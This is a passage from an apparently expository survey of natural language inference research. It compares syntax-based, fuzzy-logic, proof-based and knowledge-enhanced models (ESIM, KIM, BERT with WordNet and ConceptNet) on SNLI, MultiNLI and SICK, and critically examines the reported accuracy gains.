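| ESIM averaged with the parse-tree model | 88.6% |

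Among models that encode the two sentences separately, using a tree raised accuracy by 2.6 points, although a sequence encoder with attention inside each sentence soon reached 84.2%. Among models that align the two sentences, the tree model alone did no better than ESIM. Averaging the two models' predictions helped, but so does averaging almost any two good models. Chen and colleagues controlled for this with trees that join neighbouring words in pairs, regardless of grammar. Averaging with this control added 0.2 points, and using real parse trees added another 0.4. That further gain is statistically significant but amounts to about 40 of the 9,824 test pairs.

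One of those pairs is a contradiction whose hypothesis contains *sitting down*. ESIM aligned *sitting* equally with *reading* and *standing*, made little use of *down*, and got the label wrong. The tree model aligned the most important part of the tree with a single node of the premise and got the label right. At least one of the two models was right on 91.7% of the pairs, so they make different mistakes, but SNLI has few pairs where the difference matters.

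### A test of sensitivity to composition

If average accuracy hides what an architecture contributes, a test has to pick out the pairs where that contribution would show. *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models* (Nie, Wang and Bansal, 2018) began with seven models that scored between 85% and 88% on SNLI's development pairs, including Decomposable Attention, ESIM and a version of ESIM built on parse trees.

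They first made 971 pairs by swapping the subject and object of a premise. People judged 2% of a sample to be entailments, whereas the models answered "entailment" for 85% to 99.7% of the pairs. Another 1,783 pairs attached the same adjective to one noun in the premise and a different noun in the hypothesis. Most of the models failed there too. When ESIM trained with added swapped pairs, its accuracy on swaps rose from 2% to 99%, but on the adjective pairs it only went from 5% to 6.5%. (For BERT, as the HANS experiments found, similar training on swaps did carry over to several other constructions. Pretraining may explain the difference, though the constructions were not the same.)

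Since training can fix one construction at a time, Nie and colleagues wanted a test that was not tied to any single one. They trained a simple classifier whose only features were the content words of each sentence and the pairings of words across the two. For a pair $x$ with correct label $c^*$, they defined a *lexically misleading score*, the highest probability that this classifier gave to a wrong label:

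$$f(x,c^*)=\max_{c\neq c^*}p(c\mid x).$$

A pair counts as misleading if its score is at least 0.7, meaning that the words alone strongly suggest the wrong answer. In one such pair, a person is *not standing* in one sentence and *sitting* in the other. The word *not* and the contrast between *standing* and *sitting* both suggest a contradiction, but the two phrases describe the same state.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, misleading | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, misleading |
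|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder with LSTMs | 86.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 39.6% |
| Sentence encoder that learns its own trees | 85.9% | 50.3% | 70.7% | 38.1% |
| ESIM | 88.2% | 55.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| ESIM with parse trees | 88.1% | 57.5% | 76.1% | 48.9% |
| DIIN, which applies pattern detectors to the grid of word matches | 88.1% | 57.2% | 78.7% | 54.1% |
| ESIM trained on shuffled words | 86.8% | 45.5% | 73.7% | 41.1% |
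| ESIM without LSTMs | 82.4% | 40.5% | 69.0% | 30.3% |
| People | 88.3% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Most common label | 33.8% | 43.3% | 35.5% | 35.2% |

In the clearest case, ESIM trained on shuffled words lost only 1.4 points on SNLI as a whole but almost ten on the misleading pairs, where it barely beat always giving the most common label. Ordinary SNLI accuracy therefore seems to be a poor measure of whether a model uses word order.

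The evidence that parse trees help is weaker. Nie and colleagues report 999 misleading SNLI pairs, but their percentages fit 899, which makes the tree model's lead over ESIM 20 pairs. A lead that small could easily be chance if exactly one of the two models was right on more than about 100 of the pairs, as was probably the case. On MultiNLI's misleading pairs, the tree model leads by 0.6 points for genres in the training data and 2.3 for others. It leads in all three comparisons, so trees may help a little. Learned trees did worse than a plain sequence. DIIN, which can pick up matches between stretches of several words, has a more convincing lead over ESIM on MultiNLI, at 2.5 points on all pairs and 5.7 on the misleading ones.

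The misleading pairs were chosen because a word-based classifier gets them confidently wrong, so any model that works like that classifier will do badly on them. A model that does better isn't necessarily combining words into phrases, because a pair can also mislead a word-based classifier if it depends on world knowledge or has a doubtful label. The drop in human agreement on SNLI, from 88% to 81%, suggests that some labels are doubtful, but doubtful labels alone can't explain why the best models scored more than 20 points below people.

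### Natural logic and fuzzy logic over phrases

The models so far give one label for the whole sentence pair and never state how any two phrases relate. Natural logic, an older approach, works out those relations directly from the words of the sentence, without translating it into formulas. One version distinguishes seven relations between expressions:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | *couch*, *sofa* |
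| Forward entailment | *sprinter*, *runner* |
| Reverse entailment | *runner*, *sprinter* |
| Negation | *possible*, *impossible* |
| Alternation (cannot both hold, but neither may) | *saxophone*, *guitar* |
| Cover (at least one holds) | *animal*, *non-dog* |
| Independence | *tall*, *hungry* |

A system then combines the relations into a label for the sentence pair, accounting for words like *not* that reverse the direction of entailment. Neural natural logic, a hybrid from 2020, uses attention to align each hypothesis word with the premise and a neural network to predict one of the seven relations. It has the same difficulty with the deli pair, because *order* and *sandwich* are independent as words, and so are *placing* and *buying*.

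In *Weakly Supervised Explainable Phrasal Reasoning with Neural Fuzzy Logic*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared phrases instead of words and replaced the seven relations with the usual three labels. Hand-written rules split each sentence into phrases. Sentence-BERT, a pretrained transformer adapted for comparing texts, gives each phrase a vector, and the system aligns two phrases if each is the other's closest match. It pairs any unmatched phrase, such as an added *in the market*, with a special empty phrase. A small network then estimates the probability that each pair is an entailment, a contradiction or neutral.

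Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, turns these probabilities into scores for the sentence. Let pairs 1 to $K$ be the aligned phrases and pairs $K+1$ to $K'$ the unaligned ones. Then

$$S_E=\Bigl(\prod_{k=1}^{K'}P_k(E)\Bigr)^{1/K'},\qquad S_C=\max_{k\le K}P_k(C),\qquad S_N=\max_{k\le K'}P_k(N)\,(1-S_C).$$

Entailment requires every phrase to follow from the premise, contradiction requires only one contradictory phrase pair, and neutral requires an unsupported phrase and no contradiction. Dividing each score by the sum of the three gives probabilities. Every step is differentiable, so the network can learn about phrases from sentence labels alone.

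The deli pair shows how much depends on where the rules divide a sentence into phrases. One rule defines a verb phrase as a verb with any auxiliary, *not* or particle, so *is placing* would be one phrase and *an order* presumably another. With invented probabilities, the calculation might run as follows.

| Phrases | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a male* / *a man* | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
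| *is placing* / *buying* | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| *an order* / *a sandwich* | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| *in a deli* / *at a deli* | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The entailment score is $(0.97\times0.50\times0.20\times0.96)^{1/4}\approx0.55$. The contradiction score is 0.50 and the neutral score is $0.40\times0.50=0.20$, so entailment narrowly wins. If the network's scores for *an order* against *a sandwich* shifted slightly, to 0.70 for contradiction and 0.10 for entailment, the answer would become "contradiction", as in 2015. If the rules had kept *placing an order* and *buying a sandwich* whole, the network would have compared the right phrases.

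Wu and colleagues had people mark and label phrases in SNLI pairs, then scored each system against these annotations with $F_1$. The last column averages five scores, the three shown and two for finding unaligned phrases.

| System | Sentence accuracy | Entailing phrases | Contradictory phrases | Neutral phrases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 84.7 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 71.0 |
| Neural natural logic, word by word | 79.9% | 62.7 | 17.5 | 1.5 | 29.6 |
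| GPT-3 Davinci, prompted with examples | – | 53.8 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 42.2 |
| Same phrases, each trained directly on its sentence's label | 85.8% | 62.4 | 34.8 | 37.0 | 52.5 |
| Fuzzy logic, phrase vectors only | 79.4% | 82.4 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 59.9 |
| Fuzzy logic, phrase and sentence vectors | 87.6% | 69.9 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

The fuzzy-logic system was nearly as good as people at recognising entailing phrases but well behind them on contradictory ones, where GPT-3 beat it by 14 points or more. The word-by-word system's average is lowered by its zero on unaligned hypothesis phrases, which its design does not allow. The fairest comparison is with the row above the fuzzy-logic systems, which has the same phrases, alignments and pretrained vectors and lacks only the fuzzy-logic training. That training raised scores by 4 to 7 points on average.

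Naming the phrase relations lowers sentence accuracy. Sentence-BERT fine-tuned on whole sentences scored 91.4%, about four points more than the better fuzzy-logic system. Vectors that include the rest of the sentence improve the sentence label but make the phrase labels worse, because the network can then predict the sentence label without comparing phrases. When Wu and colleagues aligned the phrases at random but kept sentence context in the vectors, sentence accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 82.5%, while the phrase average fell from 56.0 to 38.2. A correct sentence label is therefore weak evidence that a system of this kind has related the right phrases.

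### Phrase rules from unfinished proofs

A logical prover needs an explicit relation between phrases, and without it the proof stops. *Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2018) uses the places where proofs stop to find missing phrase knowledge. In one example, the premise is *A lady is cutting up some meat precisely* and the hypothesis is *Some meat is being cut into pieces by a woman*.

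The system translates both sentences into logical formulas that treat the cutting as an event with a subject and an object. It then splits the hypothesis into small goals and looks for a match for each among the premise's formulas. The meat matches the meat and the cutting matches the cutting. WordNet supplies the rule that a lady is a woman. One goal remains, that the cutting is *into pieces*. The system collects the words attached to that goal and the words attached to the same event in the premise, and links them by a new rule:

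$$\forall y\,\bigl(\mathrm{cut}(y)\wedge\mathrm{up}(y)\wedge\mathrm{precisely}(y)\rightarrow\exists x\,(\mathrm{into}(y,x)\wedge\mathrm{piece}(x))\bigr).$$

This step is safe only if the proof should succeed, so Yanaka and colleagues took rules only from training pairs labelled entailment or contradiction. They collected 9,445 rules from the SICK data set, including some that linked *setting fire to* cameras with *burning* them, and *a field of brown grass* with *a grassy area*. Many of the phrases are discontinuous, and the examples the researchers list are missing from WordNet and a large paraphrase database.

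They then ran the prover on SICK's test pairs. Precision is roughly the share of completed proofs that gave the right label, and recall is the share of pairs that got a proof among those that should have had one.

| Rules available to the prover | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 46.5% | 76.7% |
| Word relations | 97.1% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
| Phrase rules | 85.6% | 72.1% | 83.0% |
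| Both | 84.2% | 77.3% | 84.3% |

Without any rules, the prover is almost never wrong when it finds a proof, but it misses more than half of what it should prove. Adding phrase rules to word relations raised recall by about 14 points and lowered precision by about 13, so accuracy rose by only about one point. A neural network had reached 87.1% accuracy on the same test.

The precision fell because a rule that works for one pair can be false in general. The system learned that every man is a biker from a pair whose hypothesis calls a man on a sport bike a biker. It learned that all jumping is in the air from a pair about a child jumping on a trampoline. Together these rules led it to predict contradiction for a pair about a man jumping into an empty pool. The deli pair could lead to the same mistake, because its proof needs a rule that placing an order means buying a sandwich, which is at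 best a fair guess about delis. The method also had no rules for words missing from its training pairs, so it couldn't prove that explorers are people.

### When the pretraining changes too

The models of 2015 and 2016 all started from word vectors learned on other text, and differed mainly in what they did with them. Comparing ESIM with BERT is another matter. BERT's lead of about two points on SNLI came with a different architecture, many more parameters and far more pretraining. Let $S(A,P)$ be the score of architecture $A$ with pretraining $P$. The published difference is

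$$S(A_2,P_2)-S(A_1,P_1)=\underbrace{[S(A_2,P_1)-S(A_1,P_1)]}_{\text{architecture}}+\underbrace{[S(A_2,P_2)-S(A_2,P_1)]}_{\text{pretraining}},$$

and splitting it requires $S(A_2,P_1)$, the new architecture with the old pretraining. Without that score, nobody can say how much of the gain is due to attention. Even with it, the split may be misleading, since one architecture may benefit more than another from the same pretraining.

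Results with ESIM suggest that pretraining accounts for a good share of the improvement. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave ESIM word vectors from a pretrained language model, its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on SNLI and 3.4 on MultiNLI. Replacing its sequences with parse trees had changed neither score by more than about 0.1 points. Pretraining may also explain part of the fuzzy-logic system's lead over word-by-word natural logic, because Sentence-BERT had already been trained on paraphrases before it was used on SNLI.

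Two studies from 2026 changed the architecture but kept the same pretrained model. In *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) compared two ways of using MiniLM, a small pretrained transformer. They trained both versions on the same 30,000 sentence pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI, or the same 3,722 from SICK. In the first version, MiniLM labels the sentence pair directly. In the second, a parser and fixed rules break each sentence into short statements, such as *dog chase cat*. For each hypothesis statement, MiniLM chooses a premise statement that entails or contradicts it, or chooses none. A logic solver then derives the label from these links.

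| Test pairs | MiniLM, direct | MiniLM links with logic solver |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| MultiNLI, genres in the training data | 79.1% | 61.4% |
| SICK | 87.1% | 84.2% |

Learning the links made a large difference. A MiniLM model trained on whole sentences and applied unchanged to the short statements scored 51.1% on SNLI. But the direct classifier scored highest on every dataset, with its largest lead on MultiNLI, where the text is more varied.

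Feng and Bikakis examined 2,000 errors of the logic version. In 66% of them, the translation had lost or distorted part of the meaning, and in 63% the model had chosen a wrong link; many had both problems. In 11%, a hypothesis statement needed support from several premise statements at once, which the system cannot express. The links were also biased towards entailment. On a balanced set of statement pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI, MiniLM correctly classified at least 97% of the entailments but no more than 45% of the neutral pairs. For this system, the answer to the deli pair would probably depend on whether *male place order* entails *man buy sandwich*. That is the right comparison to make, but a model that accepts most related statements would give the expected answer whether or not the inference was sound.

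Other hybrids give the neural network a smaller role. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), a network suggests which statements a syllogism prover should try first. If these don't yield a proof, the prover searches all the statements, so a bad suggestion can slow the prover but not make its answer wrong. This guarantee holds only if the sentences are already in logical form. For ordinary sentences, *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) still called it an open question how well neural translation works when combined with a prover.

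*Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) reduces the risk of translation errors by checking a language model's reasoning one step at a time. The model writes a proof in steps, each citing the statements it relies on, and gives a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The system translates each step separately and keeps those that a theorem prover can confirm. If the verdict is "uncertain", the prover tries again to reach an answer from the premises and the confirmed steps. The system does not change verdicts of true or false.

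They tested this on logic puzzles in plain English, using five language models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3. On ProverQA, whose hard problems take six to nine steps, the models averaged 65.0% accuracy when they wrote proofs and then gave their own verdicts. Translating each whole problem for the prover gave 71.5%, and the step-by-step method gave 78.8%. On FOLIO, a set of problems written by experts, the step-by-step method averaged 88.4%, against 83.1% for the best competing method. Across all the tests, the prover corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. Because the underlying models were the same, these gains come from the added machinery. The models had often derived the right intermediate facts but stopped before reaching the conclusion.

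Canoğlu and Qara did not try their method on SNLI or MultiNLI, and point out that ordinary entailment data lack the explicit logical structure it needs. A prover can confirm that a man who buys something and is in a deli buys something in a deli, but it cannot confirm that a man who places an order buys something unless this is stated in one of the premises.

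## Experiments that add knowledge from outside

When an inference needs a fact that is in neither the sentences nor the training pairs, a researcher can supply it from outside, usually from a compiled resource. Examples are WordNet, which records relations between words, and ConceptNet, a much larger network of everyday facts collected through crowdsourcing. Adding such knowledge could be an alternative to the extra data that Bowman and colleagues called for in 2015, since one entry recording that wheat and corn are different cereals might replace several labelled pairs.

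### Five features from WordNet

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017) built the Knowledge-based Inference Model (KIM) by adding WordNet to their own model, ESIM. KIM looks up five numbers for each pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word.

| Feature | Value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 1 if the words are synonyms | *felicitous*, *good*: 1 |
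| Antonymy | 1 if the words are antonyms | *wet*, *dry*: 1 |
| Hypernymy | $1-n/8$ if the second word is more general, $n$ steps up WordNet's hierarchy | *dog*, *canid*: 0.875; *dog*, *carnivore*: 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | The same, if the second word is more specific | *canid*, *dog*: 0.875 |
| Co-hyponyms | 1 if the words have the same more general word above them and are not synonyms | *dog*, *wolf*: 1 |

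A feature is 0 if its relation does not hold. Let $r_{ij}$ be the five numbers for premise word $i$ and hypothesis word $j$. The model uses them in three places.

The first is attention. ESIM scores a match by multiplying the two words' vectors, and KIM adds a bonus if WordNet relates the words in any of the five ways:

$$e_{ij}=\bar a_i^{T}\,\bar b_j+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}(r_{ij}),\qquad \beta_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{kj})}.$$

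Here $\mathbb{1}(r_{ij})$ is 1 if any of the five numbers is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues chose the size of the bonus, $\lambda$, by trying several values on the development pairs. The weights $\beta_{ij}$ determine which premise words KIM compares with hypothesis word $j$.

The bonus is the same for synonyms and antonyms, so attention alone can't show how two words relate. That information enters at the local comparison, where KIM extends ESIM's list of comparisons for each word with a weighted average of the five features:

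$$m_j=\Bigl[\bar b_j;\ \tilde b_j;\ \bar b_j-\tilde b_j;\ \bar b_j\odot\tilde b_j;\ \sum_i\beta_{ij}\,r_{ji}\Bigr].$$

The order of the indices in $r_{ji}$ matters because hypernymy runs in one direction. (KIM does the same for each premise word.)

Finally, KIM reduces the word vectors of each sentence to a few vectors of fixed size. ESIM does this by taking their average and maximum. KIM adds a weighted average, in which a small network sets each word's weight from its WordNet features, so that words with a known relation to the other sentence can count for more.

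### The wheat field and the corn field

In one SNLI test pair, a person stands in a wheat field in the premise and a corn field in the hypothesis. ESIM predicted entailment, while KIM predicted the correct label, contradiction.

WordNet places both wheat and corn under *cereal*, so their five features are $(0,0,0,0,1)$. Suppose ESIM's scores for *corn* against four of the premise words are the ones below, and that WordNet relates *corn* to none of the others. (The scores are invented.)

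| Premise word | Score with *corn* | Weight without WordNet | Weight, $\lambda=0.2$ | Weight, $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *person* | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| *standing* | 0 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| *wheat* | 1 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| *field* | 1 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

With $\lambda=0.2$, the weight on *wheat* rises only from 0.37 to 0.41. The local comparison changes more. ESIM has to detect the contradiction from the difference between two vectors that are probably close together, because *wheat* and *corn* occur in similar contexts. KIM also receives the list $(0,0,0,0,0.41)$, which explicitly indicates that *corn* aligns with a different member of the same category. It still has to learn from the labels that this pattern usually goes with contradiction, but not always, since one person can be both a singer and a pianist.

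The deli pair would gain much less, because it depends on how phrases relate and WordNet mostly relates single words. Chen and colleagues note that KIM could also use relations between phrases if a resource supplied them.

### Varying the data and the knowledge together

Chen and colleagues trained ESIM and KIM on 0.8%, 4%, 20% and all of SNLI's training pairs. They also tried adding WordNet in only one of the three places. The next table shows the results with 0.8% of the data, about 4,000 pairs.

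| Where WordNet enters | Accuracy on SNLI test pairs |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (ESIM) | 62.4% |
| Pooling only | 63.4% |
| Attention only | 66.6% |
| Local comparison only | 70.3% |
| All three | 72.6% |

The gain shrank from 10.2 points to 0.6 with the full training set, where accuracy rose from 88.0% to 88.6%, or about 60 test pairs. At 4% of the data and above, only the local comparison brought a significant gain. The best value of $\lambda$ also fell as the data grew, from 20 with the smallest set to 0.2 with the whole corpus. A bonus of 20 multiplies a related word's weight, relative to the others, by almost 500 million, while a bonus of 0.2 multiplies it by 1.2. With enough examples, ESIM evidently learns which words to align without needing the external knowledge.

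Labelled data and WordNet can therefore partly replace each other, at least for words common in photo captions. The remaining gain on SNLI was small, and Chen and colleagues could not increase it by adding ten more WordNet relations, including part and whole, or vectors trained to represent WordNet's relations.

Another way to use such a resource is to generate training data from it. *AdvEntuRe* (2018) describes a program that generates new sentence pairs from relations in WordNet and other resources and labels each pair according to the relation. Any entailment model can train on these pairs without changes to its design. *Improving Natural Language Inference Using External Knowledge in the Science Questions Domain* (Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues, 2018) reports that this method improved performance only when labelled data was limited, which matches the pattern for KIM.

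### What KIM fixed

SNLI's test pairs contain mostly the same common words as its training pairs, so accuracy on them may understate how much WordNet helps. When both models were trained only on SNLI, KIM, which uses WordNet, scored 83.5% on the one-word replacement test of Glockner and colleagues, and ESIM scored 65.6%.

| Changed word | Pairs | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 731 | 63.7% | 96.6% |
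| Vegetables | 109 | 31.2% | 79.8% |
| Nationalities | 755 | 35.9% | 73.5% |
| Countries | 613 | 25.4% | 70.8% |
| Ordinals | 663 | 21.0% | 56.6% |
| Planets | 60 | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Synonyms | 894 | 99.7% | 92.1% |

These are large gains on errors that more captions would be slow to fix, but KIM still scores below the simple WordNet rule (85.8%) and below always answering "contradiction" (87.4%). KIM's features also came from WordNet, so they included the answers to many pairs it got wrong.

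Planets are the extreme case, where KIM got three of 60 pairs right and the rule got all of them. This may be because WordNet lists Mars as an *instance* of a planet rather than a kind of planet, and KIM's five features leave instances out. Countries are also instances, but KIM did much better on them, so this is at most part of the explanation.

The gain did not clearly extend to phrases. On hand-tagged development pairs from MultiNLI, KIM's accuracy on close paraphrases fell from 84.0% to 72.0% for genres in the training data and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% for other genres. The tag frequencies that Nangia and colleagues reported imply only a few dozen such pairs in each group, and the published percentages fit 25 and 37 exactly:

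$$\frac{21}{25}=84.0\%,\quad \frac{18}{25}=72.0\%,\qquad \frac{32}{37}=86.5\%,\quad \frac{33}{37}=89.2\%.$$

So the 12-point fall is a change of three pairs, and the rise is a change of one. Even if KIM changed no other paraphrase answers in the first group, three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues point to KIM's significant five-point gain on antonyms in the unfamiliar genres, from 70.0% to 75.0%, but this also calls for caution, because those figures fit 14 and 15 correct pairs out of 20.

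### WordNet inside a transformer

KIM's changes fit only models built like ESIM. Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, looked for one that would work in any model with attention. A transformer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head has its own way of scoring how well two words match. They assigned one WordNet relation to each of five heads and raised the score of word pairs with that relation:

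$$s_h(w_1,w_2)=\frac{(L_h w_1)^{T}(R_h w_2)}{\sqrt{d}}+b\,B_h(w_1,w_2).$$

$L_h$ and $R_h$ are the head's learned matrices, $d$ is the size of the vectors it compares, and $B_h$ is 1 if the two words have head $h$'s relation and 0 otherwise. The method adds no parameters. With $b=10$, the value used in the experiments comparing layers, a related word's weight relative to unrelated words is about 22,000 times what it would otherwise be. The antonym head therefore attends almost entirely to antonyms if there are any. Because each relation has its own head, later layers can distinguish an antonym from a synonym, which KIM's single bonus does not allow.

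Li and Sethy also tested whether the model needs WordNet during training, at test time, or both. When they gave the relations to a network trained without them, its accuracy on the one-word test rose only from 48.2% to 51.0%, and its SNLI accuracy fell by almost three points. When they removed the relations from a network trained with them, its accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 57.2%. That network had apparently learned to rely on WordNet, so gaps in the database could hurt it.

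### Everyday facts from ConceptNet

WordNet covers relations such as synonymy and category membership but contains little everyday knowledge, such as what happens when a car burns. ConceptNet is broader, with 3.15 million links to WordNet's 117,000 by one count, but much of it is irrelevant to a given pair of sentences. Wang and colleagues found that adding every direct neighbour of the concepts in a premise raised the average number of concepts from 9 to 326. Their system, ConSeqNet, did best when it combined a text model with the model that used ConceptNet, and the information from ConceptNet did not help without the text.

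Kapanipathi, Thost and colleagues (2019), in *Infusing Knowledge into the Textual Entailment Task Using Graph Convolutional Networks*, filtered the neighbours with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Imagine someone who starts at a concept from the two sentences and keeps following random links, but with probability $\alpha$ jumps back to one of the starting concepts. If $S$ is the set of starting concepts and $\mathbf{A}$ holds the probabilities of following each link, the share of time $\mathbf{R}$ spent at each concept satisfies

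$$\mathbf{R}=(1-\alpha)\mathbf{A}\mathbf{R}+\alpha\mathbf{p},\qquad p_i=\begin{cases}1/|S| & \text{if } i\in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system drops neighbours with a low share. The word *girl* has more than 1,000 neighbours in ConceptNet, but the cut-off that worked best for most models on SNLI left about five new concepts per sentence pair. A graph network, which updates each concept's vector from those of its neighbours, then turns the remaining links into a vector for the classifier.

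The table compares several models with and without outside knowledge. Match-LSTM aligns words much as ESIM does, and HBMP encodes each sentence separately.

| Base model | Knowledge added | SNLI, without | SNLI, with | One-word test, without | One-word test, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | WordNet features (KIM) | 88.0% | 88.6% | 65.6% | 83.5% |
| Transformer with separate encoders and cross-attention | WordNet in attention heads | 87.2% | 88.5% | 54.1% | 79.4% |
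| Transformer reading both sentences together | WordNet in attention heads | 82.2% | 82.5% | 41.4% | 58.0% |
| BERT | WordNet in attention heads | 90.5% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Match-LSTM | ConceptNet graph | 83.6% | 83.9% | 65.1% | 78.7% |
| Match-LSTM with BERT vectors | ConceptNet graph | 85.8% | 86.0% | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| HBMP | ConceptNet graph | 84.6% | 83.8% | 60.3% | 63.6% |

Every model improved on the one-word test, and none changed by more than 1.3 points on SNLI. Kapanipathi and colleagues also report that Decomposable Attention improved from 79.3% to 85.6% on SNLI. However, their version started about seven points below the model's published score, so the gain may only have made up for a poor starting point.

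BERT is the only model in the table that scores higher on the one-word test than always answering "contradiction", and it did so even without WordNet relations. Li and Sethy note that its 94.1% equals estimated human accuracy. But the extra accuracy came mainly from contradictions. With the relations, BERT recognised 23% of the 47 neutral pairs, up from 11%, and only about 4% of the pairs it called neutral were neutral. As with KIM, outside knowledge helped less when there was more labelled data. When Li and Sethy added MultiNLI to the training data, BERT's gain from WordNet fell from 3.0 points to 0.7.

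The ConceptNet models did less well than KIM on the one-word test, and Kapanipathi and colleagues suggest that this is because the test suits WordNet. There may also be a simpler reason. Their graph network used a single type of link for all of ConceptNet's relations, so it could learn that two concepts were connected, but not directly whether one was a kind of the other or its opposite. (The vectors it started from may have held some of this information.)

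They chose ConceptNet because real inferences need facts beyond word meaning. The one-word test does not measure that advantage. SNLI shows almost no gain, although Bowman found that about half of a sample of its pairs needed background knowledge. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, also found no gain with a stronger starting model, ESIM's encoder with BERT vectors fine-tuned on SNLI. This model scored 89.2% alone. It scored 89.0% to 89.1% with ConceptNet in the attention weights, with facts generated by COMET (a language model trained to complete ConceptNet entries), or with both.

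The facts may be part of the problem. For *The dog is walking in the snow* and the relation "has a", COMET proposed *bone* for the dog and *effect of freeze* for the walking, and the system kept only the second. The system generated facts for each sentence separately, so it could not select the ones relevant to the hypothesis.

### Relations between phrases

Word databases cover few phrases. WordNet covers 86% of the distinct words in the SICK data set but less than 1% of its distinct two- and three-word phrases. The Paraphrase Database covers about 5% of those phrases. A program built it by linking English expressions that translate to the same foreign phrase, and its largest version has more than 77 million pairs of words or phrases.

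The database treated each pair as roughly equivalent in meaning, which is often wrong. *Distant* and *remote* are equivalent, but *little girl* entails *girl* and not vice versa, *nobody* excludes *someone*, and *car* and *family* are unrelated. In *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing*, Pavlick, Bos and colleagues labelled the pairs with relations from natural logic. Crowd workers labelled the 9,600 pairs that occurred in SICK, and a classifier trained on half of these labelled the other half with 79% accuracy.

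One experiment compared two kinds of evidence of how phrases are related. A classifier that used only how phrases occur in English text mistook 26% of mutually exclusive pairs for equivalent ones, because opposites appear in similar contexts. The word vectors that confuse Mexico with Peru have the same problem. A classifier that used evidence from translations instead made this error on 6% of pairs, since opposites rarely share a translation. But translations were almost no help in recognising that one phrase is more general than another, and the final classifier used both kinds of evidence.

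Pavlick and colleagues then gave the labelled relations to Nutcracker, a system that translates sentences into logic and searches for a proof of entailment or contradiction. It outputs "neutral" if it finds neither.

| Relations available | Accuracy on SICK | Pairs with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 878 |
| WordNet | 77.5% | 1,051 |
| Paraphrase Database, every pair treated as equivalent | 77.5% | 1,091 |
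| Paraphrase Database with relation labels | 78.0% | 1,197 |
| WordNet and labelled Paraphrase Database | 78.4% | 1,230 |
| WordNet and Paraphrase Database with human labels | 78.6% | 1,232 |

Adding the labelled database to WordNet produced 17% more proofs but raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. Better labels would not have helped much, because human labels yielded only two more proofs than the classifier's labels. About 2,150 of the test pairs are entailments or contradictions, and the system still found no proof for at least 40% of them. Missing relations or the translation into logic probably limited the system more than label quality did.

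A correct relation can also cause a wrong answer. People judged *piano* and *keyboard* to be closely related, which led the system to conclude that someone not playing piano contradicts a person playing a keyboard, when the right label is neutral. The classifier had wrongly marked the two words as unrelated, so with its labels the system found no proof and correctly guessed neutral.

### Grouped relations in a prompt

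Large language models can receive outside facts as text, without any change to their design. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025) tested this with six small language models. The system extracts the nouns and verbs from both sentences, with their modifiers, and looks for links between them in ConceptNet, including indirect links through a shared concept. It then sorts the results into four groups: hypothesis terms that are equivalent to premise terms or more general, terms that differ or exclude each other, hypothesis terms that are more specific, and hypothesis terms with no link.

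Suppose the premise is that an old man in a long-sleeved white shirt is walking to work, and the hypothesis is that the man is wearing shorts and a T-shirt as he jogs. The system puts *old man is a man* in the first group and *walk is distinct from jog* in the second, which helps. It also wrongly records that a long-sleeved white shirt is a T-shirt, which would favor entailment.

The language model judges the pair four times, once with each group in its prompt, and a decision tree combines the four answers into one label. The tables give average accuracy over ten samples of 600 pairs from each data set.

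| Model | SNLI, no relations | SNLI, groups and tree | SICK, no relations | SICK, groups and tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 63.1% | 74.7% | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 61.5% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 73.6% | 78.9% | 85.5% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.3% | 67.3% | 76.5% | 84.3% |
| Phi-3 | 76.3% | 83.2% | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 87.4% | 87.8% | 74.0% | 81.6% |

Phi-3 Medium's change on SNLI is no larger than chance would produce, while Llama 3.1 gained 11.6 points. But the comparison favours the decision tree, because the researchers fitted it on labelled pairs from each data set and gave the baseline none. A majority vote over the four answers, which needs no labels, did about as well as the baseline or worse.

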